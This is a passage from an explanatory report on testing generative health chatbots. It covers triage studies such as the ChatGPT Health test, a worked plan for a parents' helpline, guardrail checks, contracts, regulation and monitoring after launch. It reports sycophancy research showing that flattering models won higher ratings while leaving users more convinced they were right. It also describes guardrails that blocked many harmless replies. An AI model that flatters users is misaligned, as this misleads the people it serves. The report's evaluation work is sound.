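A symptom checker could reduce the first kind of failure because it asks about sudden onset even if the user doesn't mention it. Bean and colleagues didn't test one, so their trial can't show that it would have worked better. A hybrid system might get the same benefit by requiring the model to ask certain questions before it gives advice.

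The trial also casts doubt on testing with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs did better than the people had, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. An operator that relied on either test could expect far better results than its users would get.

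### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 cases in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

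The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

- A: monitor the symptoms at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the cases had one right answer, and the other half were borderline, with two acceptable answers. Among the cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 65% of responses, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department. It was most accurate at the intermediate levels, B (93%) and C (77%). In the borderline cases, 96% of its answers were acceptable.

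The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited their ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reported under-triage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It didn't mention that these cases came from only two scenarios. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer had raised this problem before publication and pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the answers. If all the responses to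 a scenario succeeded or failed together, the 64 responses to the two emergency scenarios would carry only as much information as two responses.

The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these in the main test would have lowered the rate of under-triage from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use.

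### How the answer format changed the results

The test's prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied how much these instructions affected the results. An earlier version had the bolder title "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". They added "only" after a second experiment contradicted part of the first.

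In the first experiment, the researchers wrote an asthma case and had five models answer it 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 letter answers and in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The forced choice seemed to cause the errors in three of the five models.

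The second experiment tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording of the case, the kind of answer required, or both. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Required answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
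| Original | A letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | A letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the forced choice seemed to help. The models under-triaged 17% of emergencies with the original forced-choice prompt and 50% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. The claim that forced choice causes the failures is therefore wrong for these cases.

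But many of the free-text answers scored as misses were fairly cautious. For symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the judges had to choose between 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, and they often chose the former. Kopka and Feufel suggest repeating the analysis with such borderline advice in different categories to see how much the score changes.

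Fraile Navarro and colleagues also argue that triage is a conversation. By their count, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a question. A test with only one message therefore scores the first reply as if it were the final advice.

The criticism is fair, but the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that a longer conversation would solve the problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked, and many still left out symptoms or missed good suggestions. Conditional advice works only if the patient carries out the check, understands the result and acts on it. For someone struggling to breathe, a plain instruction to go to hospital may be safer.

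### Which of the ChatGPT Health findings hold up

The 52% figure is not reliable as a general rate of missed emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that such figures depend strongly on format, and the original study also had too few emergency scenarios. According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the product is safe.

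The asthma result held across formats, though it may not be an error. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 responses to the version with only symptoms. In every format, the six models in the second experiment also mostly recommended less urgent care than an emergency visit. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The three doctors in the original study classed the case as an emergency, but the doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. A health service would need its own specialists to settle such cases before it could count the errors.

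The result for diabetic ketoacidosis is harder to dismiss. In the version with blood tests, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses, even though the condition is always an emergency. (Four of the five patients were described as Black, but with eight responses per group this could easily be chance.) The six other models got this case right every time, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of its 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had also got that variation right, so their experiment doesn't rule out the failures in the others.

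The findings about suicide are the most worrying, and the reply didn't test them. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line's number, but it did so in only four of the 14 cases Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote about patients with suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal blood tests, which were irrelevant to the danger. These were single messages in the test's artificial format, so the banner could appear more or less often in ordinary use, but a safeguard that disappears because of irrelevant information is unreliable.

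In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the patient safety specialist Sumant Ranji concludes from this study and the Oxford trial that patients should not use public LLMs for triage yet. This advice is sensible for people who can reach a doctor or a good medical phone line. The evidence is less clear for people who would otherwise decide alone, because laypeople miss about a third of emergencies in tests, and the Oxford trial found no difference in triage between people with and without an LLM.

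### Tests of newer models

Newer models still miss some emergencies, though results vary a lot between them. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers scored answers to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5 runs from about 2% to 19%.

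On the 45 real cases from people seeking help online, newer ChatGPT versions erred in the opposite direction, and Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement over older versions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on made 217 errors in 450 answers, 216 of them over-triage. Its accuracy was 52%, lower than that of a program that always recommended making an appointment. The same company's models can therefore under-triage in one test and over-triage in another, depending on the cases and the prompt.

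Kopka and colleagues also tried asking each model ten times and keeping the least urgent answer. This raised accuracy by four percentage points on average, mainly because it corrected over-triage. But the set included only two emergencies, so missing one could have little effect on measured accuracy. A health service would be unwise to adopt the rule on this evidence.

More consistent answers aren't necessarily safer. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a general-purpose model on symptom descriptions in Japanese. Changing the settings removed most of the random variation in the model's answers, but it still under-triaged cases with warning signs.

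A model's stated confidence is a poor safeguard too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 under-triaged emergencies, all with high stated confidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's confidence scores didn't predict which answers to the same case were right. An operator that transferred patients to a nurse only when the model's stated confidence was low would probably miss many of the worst mistakes.

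Records from real patients avoid some of the problems with invented cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares the triage decisions of seven LLMs with those of doctors for 39,375 emergency patients at a Greek university hospital. The best models chose the same triage level as the doctors 61.7% of the time. Some disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes, and hospital triage differs from advising someone at home. But the study shows that researchers can test models on tens of thousands of real cases, which would include far more emergencies than the two in the ChatGPT Health test.

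### From test cases to health services

None of these studies followed a health service that replaced a nurse line or protocol-based triage with a generative model. Kopka and colleagues' review also found no study that compared people using symptom checkers with people using phone lines. The experiments can therefore identify risks of such a replacement, but they can't show whether patients would be better or worse off.

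The missing comparison matters because better advice doesn't always change what patients do. An evaluation cited in the review found that symptom checkers didn't seem to reduce the use of NHS services. A generative model might increase it by sending many people with minor illnesses to a doctor, which could lengthen the wait for everyone else even if the model's advice to each person was safe.

Even a large before-and-after comparison could miss a serious change. Suppose that 2% of calls to a nurse line are emergencies, that nurses under-triage 5% of those, and that a model would under-triage 8%. In 100,000 calls, the model would under-triage 160 emergencies, compared with 100 for nurses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,050 emergencies under each system, or more than 50,000 calls to each. Overall accuracy would hardly change because emergencies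 are rare.

Researchers would also have to find out what happened to patients afterwards, since a call record can't show that someone who was told to wait ended up in intensive care. Kopka and Feufel recommend starting with representative vignettes, then testing whether people make better decisions with the tool, and finally running clinical trials with real patients. For the trials, a health service could randomly assign callers to the old or new system and compare hospital admissions, deaths and unnecessary visits. Medical device rules may require some of this evidence anyway.

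## Managing the change before launch

An organization can do most of its testing before any user sees a generated reply. An invented example shows how much work this takes. A charity's helpline for new parents has a scripted chatbot with 400 approved replies about feeding, sleep, common illnesses and mood. The chatbot handles 1,500 conversations a week, and nurses answer the phone from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Parents complain that the chatbot misunderstands them, so the charity wants to replace it with a generative model.

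### Listing what the script guaranteed

The charity begins by listing what parents could count on from the scripted system, including limits that nobody designed as safeguards (as with Tessa's frequent reply that it had no answer). A senior nurse then decides which of these guarantees the new system must keep. The project team has a deadline and the supplier has a contract to win, so neither should make that decision.

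| What the script did | Decision | In the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Told parents of a feverish baby under three months to get urgent medical help | Keep word for word | Stored reply |
| Gave a crisis number to parents who mentioned self-harm | Keep word for word | Stored reply |
| Never gave a dose of medicine | Keep | Check on every reply before it goes out |
| Discussed only four subjects | Keep | Instructions to the model, plus tests |
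| Showed a "talk to a nurse" button on every screen | Keep | Same button |
| Gave every parent the same wording | Give up | Tests that the advice itself stays the same |

The charity also needs to measure how often the script met each guarantee, because it may not always have done so. Suppose the nurses search old messages and find 50 about feverish babies under three months. The script sent the urgent advice to the 40 parents who wrote "fever" or "temperature", but missed ten who wrote things like "he's burning up". It met the guarantee 80% of the time, and the new system must beat that rate.

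### Defining a serious error

Before testing the model, the charity writes down what counts as a serious error. Its definition covers any reply that could:

- delay urgent care
- lead to a wrong dose of medicine
- put a baby to sleep in an unsafe position
- leave a parent who mentions self-harm without crisis help

The definition includes omissions, such as leaving out an instruction to call a doctor tonight.

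Clinicians may still apply the same definition differently. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians marked the same 94 messages to a mental health chatbot. For 80 of the messages, they agreed on whether a rule about crisis resources was relevant, but they gave the same severity rating to only 59. In the pilot round, every disagreement about crisis resources came from two unclear definitions, which one clinician later settled in writing. The charity can find such gaps with little effort by having two nurses grade 50 practice replies separately, and can then rewrite the definition wherever they differ.

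The charity should also set its pass marks now, because a team that has already seen three serious errors will be tempted to find reasons why three is acceptable. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticizes an FDA discussion paper on generative medical devices for not explaining how developers should write the requirements behind their pass marks.

### Rerunning every question the script answered

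The 400 approved replies also serve as an answer key for testing the model. For each reply, the charity takes five real messages from the logs that should have received it, which gives 2,000 test messages. It sends each one to the model three times because answers can vary between runs. Grading the 6,000 answers at two minutes each takes 200 hours, or about five weeks for one nurse.

The graders need more than the old text to compare against, so for each approved reply a nurse lists the points that any correct answer must contain, such as the baby's age and the temperature at which to call a doctor. Graders can then see when a point is missing. Sometimes the model will be right and the script out of date. The charity should then correct the script at once, because parents are still using it.

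This test covers only questions that the script's writers foresaw, so the charity adds a second set, taken from messages that the script failed to understand. Nurses have to write the answers to these because no approved ones exist, but these are the questions that made the charity want a new system.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the new system answers real questions, but parents see only the old system's replies. The FDA is considering this method, which it calls "shadow deployment", as one way to confirm that a generative medical device works, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

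Four weeks would give the charity 6,000 conversations. Nurses would grade both systems' replies in a random sample of 600, using the same definition of a serious error. None of the published tests of government chatbots included a fair comparison like this. If the model makes no serious errors in the sample, the upper bound on its serious error rate is 0.5%.

Urgent messages need a separate count. If 2% of parents write about something urgent, the four weeks will contain about 120 such conversations, but the random sample will include only about 12. Nurses should read all 120. They can find most by collecting every conversation that either system treated as urgent, and use the random sample to estimate how many urgent conversations both systems missed.

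A shadow run properly tests only the model's first reply. After that, the parent is responding to the script, so the rest of the conversation doesn't show how they would have responded to the model. During the run, the charity must tell parents if another company will process their messages, and a nurse must check each day for emergencies that the model recognized and the script missed.

### Outside experts and real parents

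The charity next invites people who had no part in building the system to look for failures. Suitable testers include a children's nurse from another organization, a pharmacist, a psychiatrist who treats new mothers, and a worker from a refugee charity who knows how parents with little English describe illness. The charity gives them access to the system and the definition of a serious error, but not the test questions, because those could steer them toward subjects it has already covered.

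The failures that testers find go into the permanent test set. Testers need to start early enough for their findings to change the decision. NEDA asked helpline volunteers to test Tessa too late, after it had announced that the helpline would close.

Parents should also test the system. Simulated parents are no substitute, as the Oxford trial of medical advice showed. The charity can give each of 30 parents a written situation, let them use the chatbot, and ask what they would do next. Some may read a correct answer and still decide to wait until morning, a problem that grading the text would miss.

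### Releasing in stages

GOV.UK Chat and Canada's AI Answers both reached the public in steps. The charity's plan adds a written condition for moving from each stage to the next:

| Stage | Who gets generated replies | Condition for moving on | Upper bound on serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parents in 300 daytime conversations, after a nurse approves each reply | No serious errors in the model's drafts | 1% of conversations |
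| 2 | A random 5% of parents for eight weeks | No serious errors in 600 conversations | 0.5% |
| 3 | A random 25% of parents for eight weeks | No serious errors in 3,000 conversations | 0.1% |
| 4 | All parents | Continued monitoring | |

The first stage follows the advice of a committee of outside advisers to the FDA. In November 2025, Orrick reports, the committee recommended that makers of generative therapy chatbots begin with a clinician supervising and move to partly independent use as the evidence allows. Nurses who approve hundreds of good replies in a row may stop reading closely, so the charity can mix in practice replies with planted errors and count how many the nurses catch.

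Requiring no serious errors is strict, since a model that averages one in every 3,000 conversations would fail stage 3 about 63% of the time. But simply repeating a failed stage would give an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. A model with a serious error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing stage 1 on a single attempt, and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three. After a serious error, the charity should therefore find the cause, correct it, rerun the 2,000 questions and start the stage again.

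Even after 3,000 conversations without a serious error, a helpline with this volume could still have one or two a week. A small organization can't wait years for better evidence, so it has good reason to keep stored replies for the most dangerous subjects. The charity should also keep the script running throughout and, before stage 2, write down which events would make it switch back.

### Testing the handoff

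The charity tests transfers to a nurse before each stage. The model may fail to offer a transfer, or may announce one without starting it. Even a transfer that works may reach an empty office at 3 a.m.

Testers send 60 messages that need a nurse, at different times of day and night, and record how many reach a person and how long each takes to get there. Even if all 60 succeed, up to 5% of such transfers could still fail. The software should start a transfer whenever the model's reply includes a promise to transfer the user, and outside office hours it should show a phone number that someone answers at that time.

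The charity also has to check that it has enough nurses. If the script passed 6% of conversations to them and the model passes 10%, they will receive 150 conversations a week instead of 90. A longer queue could then cancel out much of the benefit of recognizing more urgent cases.

### Letting the model choose among approved replies

The charity may not need generated replies. Its parents complained about being misunderstood, and a model can interpret their messages without writing the answers, as Woebot's product leads suggested. The software gives the model the parent's message and a numbered list of the 400 replies. The model returns one number, and the software sends the matching reply. If the model returns the number for "none of these", or anything other than a number on the list, the parent sees a stored message and the button for a nurse.

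Parents would then receive only text that a nurse has approved, so the old sign-off still applies. Testing is also faster, because each of the 2,000 questions has a known correct number and software can mark 6,000 answers in minutes instead of 200 hours.

With this design, the chatbot still can't answer a question its writers didn't foresee, combine two pieces of advice or adjust a reply to what a parent has already tried. It can also send an approved reply to the wrong person, as Woebot did to the BBC's imaginary 12-year-old. The design is probably still the best starting point for a narrow subject with serious risks, and the charity can later add generated replies on subjects where a mistake does little harm.

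### Fixed replies for dangerous subjects

In another design, the model writes most replies, but a classifier checks each message first and sends stored text if the subject is dangerous. Woebot's generative version handled possible crises this way. The charity would use stored text for messages about self-harm, fever in young babies, breathing problems and swallowed medicines.

Parents in a crisis get wording that experts chose carefully, though it may feel cold to someone who has just described something so painful. The classifier will also raise false alarms. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 weekly conversations are urgent, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 102 conversations a week, of which only 28 or 29 are urgent. Nearly three-quarters of the parents who get an emergency message won't need it, and some will learn to ignore such messages.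 A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies.

### Checks that clinicians write

A third design checks the model's reply after it has written one. In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a study of checks based on rules that two clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, had corrected and finalized. There were four rules:

- In a crisis, or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
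- If the user's distress or difficulty in coping is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medicine it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not set a numeric target or approve of the behavior.

The last rule would have blocked Tessa's advice on calorie deficits if the system had detected that the conversation was about disordered eating. It would also block a reply saying that 1,200 calories a day is too few, because that reply contains a number too.

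To apply the rules, the system breaks each exchange into 16 facts. An LLM supplies 15 of them by answering questions such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide. Ordinary software supplies the last by searching the reply for 988 or 911. Fixed rules then use these facts to decide whether to send the reply, add a line about professional help, or block it and send a stored message. The researchers checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one decision. A reviewer can therefore trace a blocked reply to a particular rule and fact.

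The researchers compared this system with an LLM judge on 294 single exchanges. The judge was the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and had the same rules in its prompt. The two agreed in only 35% of cases, and each had clear weaknesses.

| Result | Rule-based system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number from a reply that had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Wrongly flagged a reply under the crisis rule | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
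| Missed a reply that broke the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in a sample of harmless exchanges | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The judge's mistakes about crisis numbers were strange, because the same model identified a crisis resource in 54 of those 55 replies when the researchers asked only whether one was present. An operator that uses an LLM judge should therefore use ordinary software to check anything a text search can settle. The study can't show whether the two methods differ in how often they miss crises. With 2 misses in 13, the true miss rate for either could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

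The second experiment used replies to 500 health questions that sounded risky but that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. The system at first blocked 6% of the replies, but it blocked 16% after the clinicians clarified some rules and the researchers reworded the questions put to the model. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 verdicts, so the rules themselves contributed little to the increase. Most of it came from a narrower definition of acute distress, which led the model to answer in the wrong format in 56 cases. In those cases, the system treated the user's distress as unknown, and therefore as a crisis.

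The researchers treated unknown facts as dangerous by default, and the clinicians agreed to keep that default after seeing its drawbacks. Under it, the system sent only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged and added a line about professional help to 364. If the system had ignored unknown facts, it would have blocked 24 replies and sent 471 unchanged. Sending every exchange with an unknown fact to a person would have required 431 human reviews. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is "not ready for deployment to users".

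The study tested only single exchanges and one fact-finding model, and it didn't measure whether users would be better off. The checks took 14 seconds per exchange, compared with 4 for the judge, adding a long wait to the time needed to write a reply. Still, a small change in a check's wording nearly tripled the number of blocked replies, so an operator should rerun its tests after editing a guardrail, just as it would after changing the model.

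For the parents' helpline, the rule about doses looks the most practical. The two clinicians agreed on whether it was relevant for 93 of 94 messages, and the rule-based system and the judge gave the same result on it 95% of the time. The crisis rule needs a different solution, because software can add a missing phone number, so it makes little sense to block a helpful reply for lacking one.

### Contract terms that prevent silent updates

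All of this testing applies to one version of the system, so the charity's contract has to stop the supplier from changing it quietly. A promise to "maintain and improve the service" isn't enough, since a supplier could call almost any new feature an improvement. Five terms do most of the work:

- **Notice.** The supplier tells the charity in writing before it changes the model, the prompt, the search settings, the guardrails or a subcontractor. The notice period must be long enough for new tests. With five weeks of grading and a four-week shadow run, the charity needs about three months.
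- **Approval.** No change reaches parents until a named person at the charity agrees to it. The contract should list new generative features separately, because NEDA and Tessa's supplier disagreed about whether their contract allowed one.
- **Fixed versions.** The supplier uses a dated version of the model and records which version wrote each reply.
- **Access to logs.** The charity can download complete conversations, including the passages the search found, without asking the supplier to select them.
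- **The right to revert.** The supplier restores the previous version within a set number of hours when the charity asks, and the charity owns the script's text and can run it elsewhere.

Each term has limits. Model developers retire old versions, as happened to both models in Woebot's trial, so fixing the version only gives the charity time to test the replacement. Urgent security repairs can't wait three months, so the contract should allow them with immediate notice and a shorter test afterward. A small charity has no power to negotiate with a large AI developer, but it can ask the company that builds its chatbot to accept these terms and pass on any notice from the developer.

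Governments have begun to ask for similar protection. M-25-22, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, tells federal agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a system under contract. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how medical device makers could detect and respond to updates by model developers, and has mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

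### When the law requires a new review

Whether an organization must have a swap reviewed depends mostly on what the chatbot does and who runs it.

| Rules | Who they cover | Does a swap from script to model need a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on device changes | Makers of authorized medical devices in the US | Almost certainly, by the FDA |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Suppliers and users of health software in England | Yes, by their own clinical safety officers |
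| US rules on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Yes, by the agency, if the use is high-impact |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| California's AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | No |

The maker of an authorized medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. As an exception, the FDA can approve certain future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan." The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include a description of each change, a test protocol with pass marks, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps those three parts.

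The 2024 text recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Replacing a whole script with a generative model would hardly fit that description, so it would almost certainly need a new application. A maker might be able to plan for a particular model upgrade, but an update that the model's developer makes without telling the maker can't comply with a plan, because the maker must run the agreed tests before releasing a change.

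These rules don't cover most chatbots, because their makers have never sought the FDA's authorization. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The advisers who met in November 2025 discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Besides supervised use at first, they recommended trials that exclude as few people as possible, a count of the harms the chatbot fails to detect, and a way to reach urgent help with one tap. The generative Woebot's trial would not have met the recommendation on exclusions, because it left out people with a suicide plan.

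In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks how it should handle changes to generative devices. Arnold & Porter describe options that range from the maker keeping a record in its own files to the FDA authorizing each change in advance. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the FDA has raised this tradeoff before but has been reluctant to make it. None of this is binding yet. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

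Two clinical safety standards apply to health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Under the 2018 text of both, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees a log of possible hazards and a safety case (a written argument that the system is safe enough). Both standards also apply this process to later modifications. Replacing a script with a generative model would introduce new hazards, such as invented advice, so the supplier and the health service would each have to update their safety case.

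No outside body has to approve that case, so how well the standards work depends on the officer's independence and skill. If the parents' helpline were an NHS service, the steps it has taken so far would supply most of the evidence. A chatbot that advises on individual symptoms may also count as a medical device and fall under separate rules.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its impact before using it, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that replaced a script with a model in deciding benefit claims would have to meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer waived them. A chatbot that only explains the rules might not be covered,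 even though wrong explanations can also cost people money.

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. An organization that makes such a change to another company's system takes on the provider's duties.

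Replacing a simple script with a generative model may count under the Act as introducing a new AI system rather than modifying an existing one, because software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The model would then need a first assessment, but only if its use is high-risk, such as deciding eligibility for public benefits or triaging emergency patients. General advice for new parents probably isn't high-risk, though the provider would still have to make clear that parents are dealing with an AI. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

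California's law on reaching a person, in force from January 1, 2027, applies during a large business's regular hours. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business that doesn't connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes can instead offer an appointment within one business day. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. The law exempts email and web forms from the 15-minute limit and exempts hospitals' communications about care from all its requirements.

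The law requires no testing or review before a company launches a chatbot. Replacing a scripted system with a generative model could still add a disclosure duty, because the law defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". A generative model meets that definition, but a plain menu of stored replies probably doesn't. A company whose chatbot meets it must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if customers could reasonably be misled.

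Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, reports that a rule New York City proposed in October 2026 would cover old phone menus as well as AI, and would presume that a business is breaking the rule if its automated system offers no way to reach a person. The rule would also treat repeatedly and unreasonably giving customers wrong answers as a deceptive practice, so a business could be liable for a bad script as well as a bad model.

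## Monitoring after launch and deciding when to roll back

A generative system can get worse after it has passed every test. Its supplier may change the model, the rules it describes may change, or users may start asking about something new. Operators therefore have to keep checking live replies. They also need to set a rollback trigger before launch, which is a condition under which they must withdraw the system.

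Operators have little guidance on how to monitor a generative system after launch or when to roll it back. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners had no agreed standards to work from and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would start a review. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had found an anomaly. Even a careful operator like the Government Digital Service does not say, in its account of GOV.UK Chat's automatic monitors, what result would lead it to withdraw the service.

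### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random expert review | The overall rate of serious errors | Failures on rare subjects |
| Review of risky subjects | Failures where mistakes do most harm | Subjects that nobody thought to list |
| Complaints | Failures that users recognize | Wrong answers that users believe |
| Handoff rate | A sudden change in how the model behaves | Whether the right people reached a person |
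| Repeat contacts | Problems that the system left unsolved | Users who gave up, or who haven't yet found the mistake |
| Automated marking | Known faults, across every reply | Faults that the marking rules don't cover |

Suppose a service sends 5,000 replies a day and experts review a random 400 of them. As in the shadow run, the random sample will contain few emergencies, so reviewers should also read every reply that software flags as being about an emergency. If the software flags 1% of replies, reviewers will have 50 of these to read a day, which will take less than two hours.

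Complaints arrive slowly. If one in 50 people who received a serious error complained, a service that made 25 serious errors a day would get a complaint every two days on average, which a busy manager could easily dismiss as bad luck. Each complaint is still valuable because it identifies a real failure, and staff can search the logs for similar replies.

Handoff rates are hard to interpret without reading conversations. If transfers to a person fall from 6% of conversations to 4%, the model may be solving more problems, or it may have stopped offering transfers to people who need them. Repeat contacts can take a long time to reveal a problem, since someone who gets a wrong answer about tax may not find out until the following year.

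### Why good ratings and quiet phones can hide harm

People often prefer replies that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with and flatter users too much. The preprint (Cheng, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. The sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted those models more and were more willing to use them again.

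Users also can't rate an answer lower for an error they don't notice, and most people who ask a medical question don't know enough to spot a wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public gave inaccurate AI answers an average trustworthiness score of 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Phone statistics can also mislead by leaving out people whom automation served badly. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US pensions agency, found that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its phone service had improved. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000, partly through a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents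 said it had resolved their issue on first contact. But the survey is offered only to callers who speak to an employee, so it excludes anyone who dealt only with the automated system. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website, but neither gives a comparable figure.

The agency's average wait of 7 minutes in September 2025 is also accurate but narrow, because it counts everyone who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and people who chose a callback got one after about an hour. The average also leaves out the waits on another 25 million calls that ended without any service during the year.

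An operator can follow up with a random sample of people who used only the chatbot, asking them a week later what they did and whether it worked. This would reveal some of the wrong answers that satisfied them at the time.

### Using a model to mark every reply

An LLM judge can check all 5,000 daily replies, but serious errors are so rare that its false alarms outnumber them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. If 0.1% of replies contain a serious error, the judge flags about 104 replies a day, of which four or five are real errors. If the rate rises to 0.5%, it flags about 122, of which 22 or 23 are real. The daily number of flags varies by ten or so anyway, so a fivefold increase in serious errors could be mistaken for chance variation.

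In principle, operators can correct for the judge's mistakes:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

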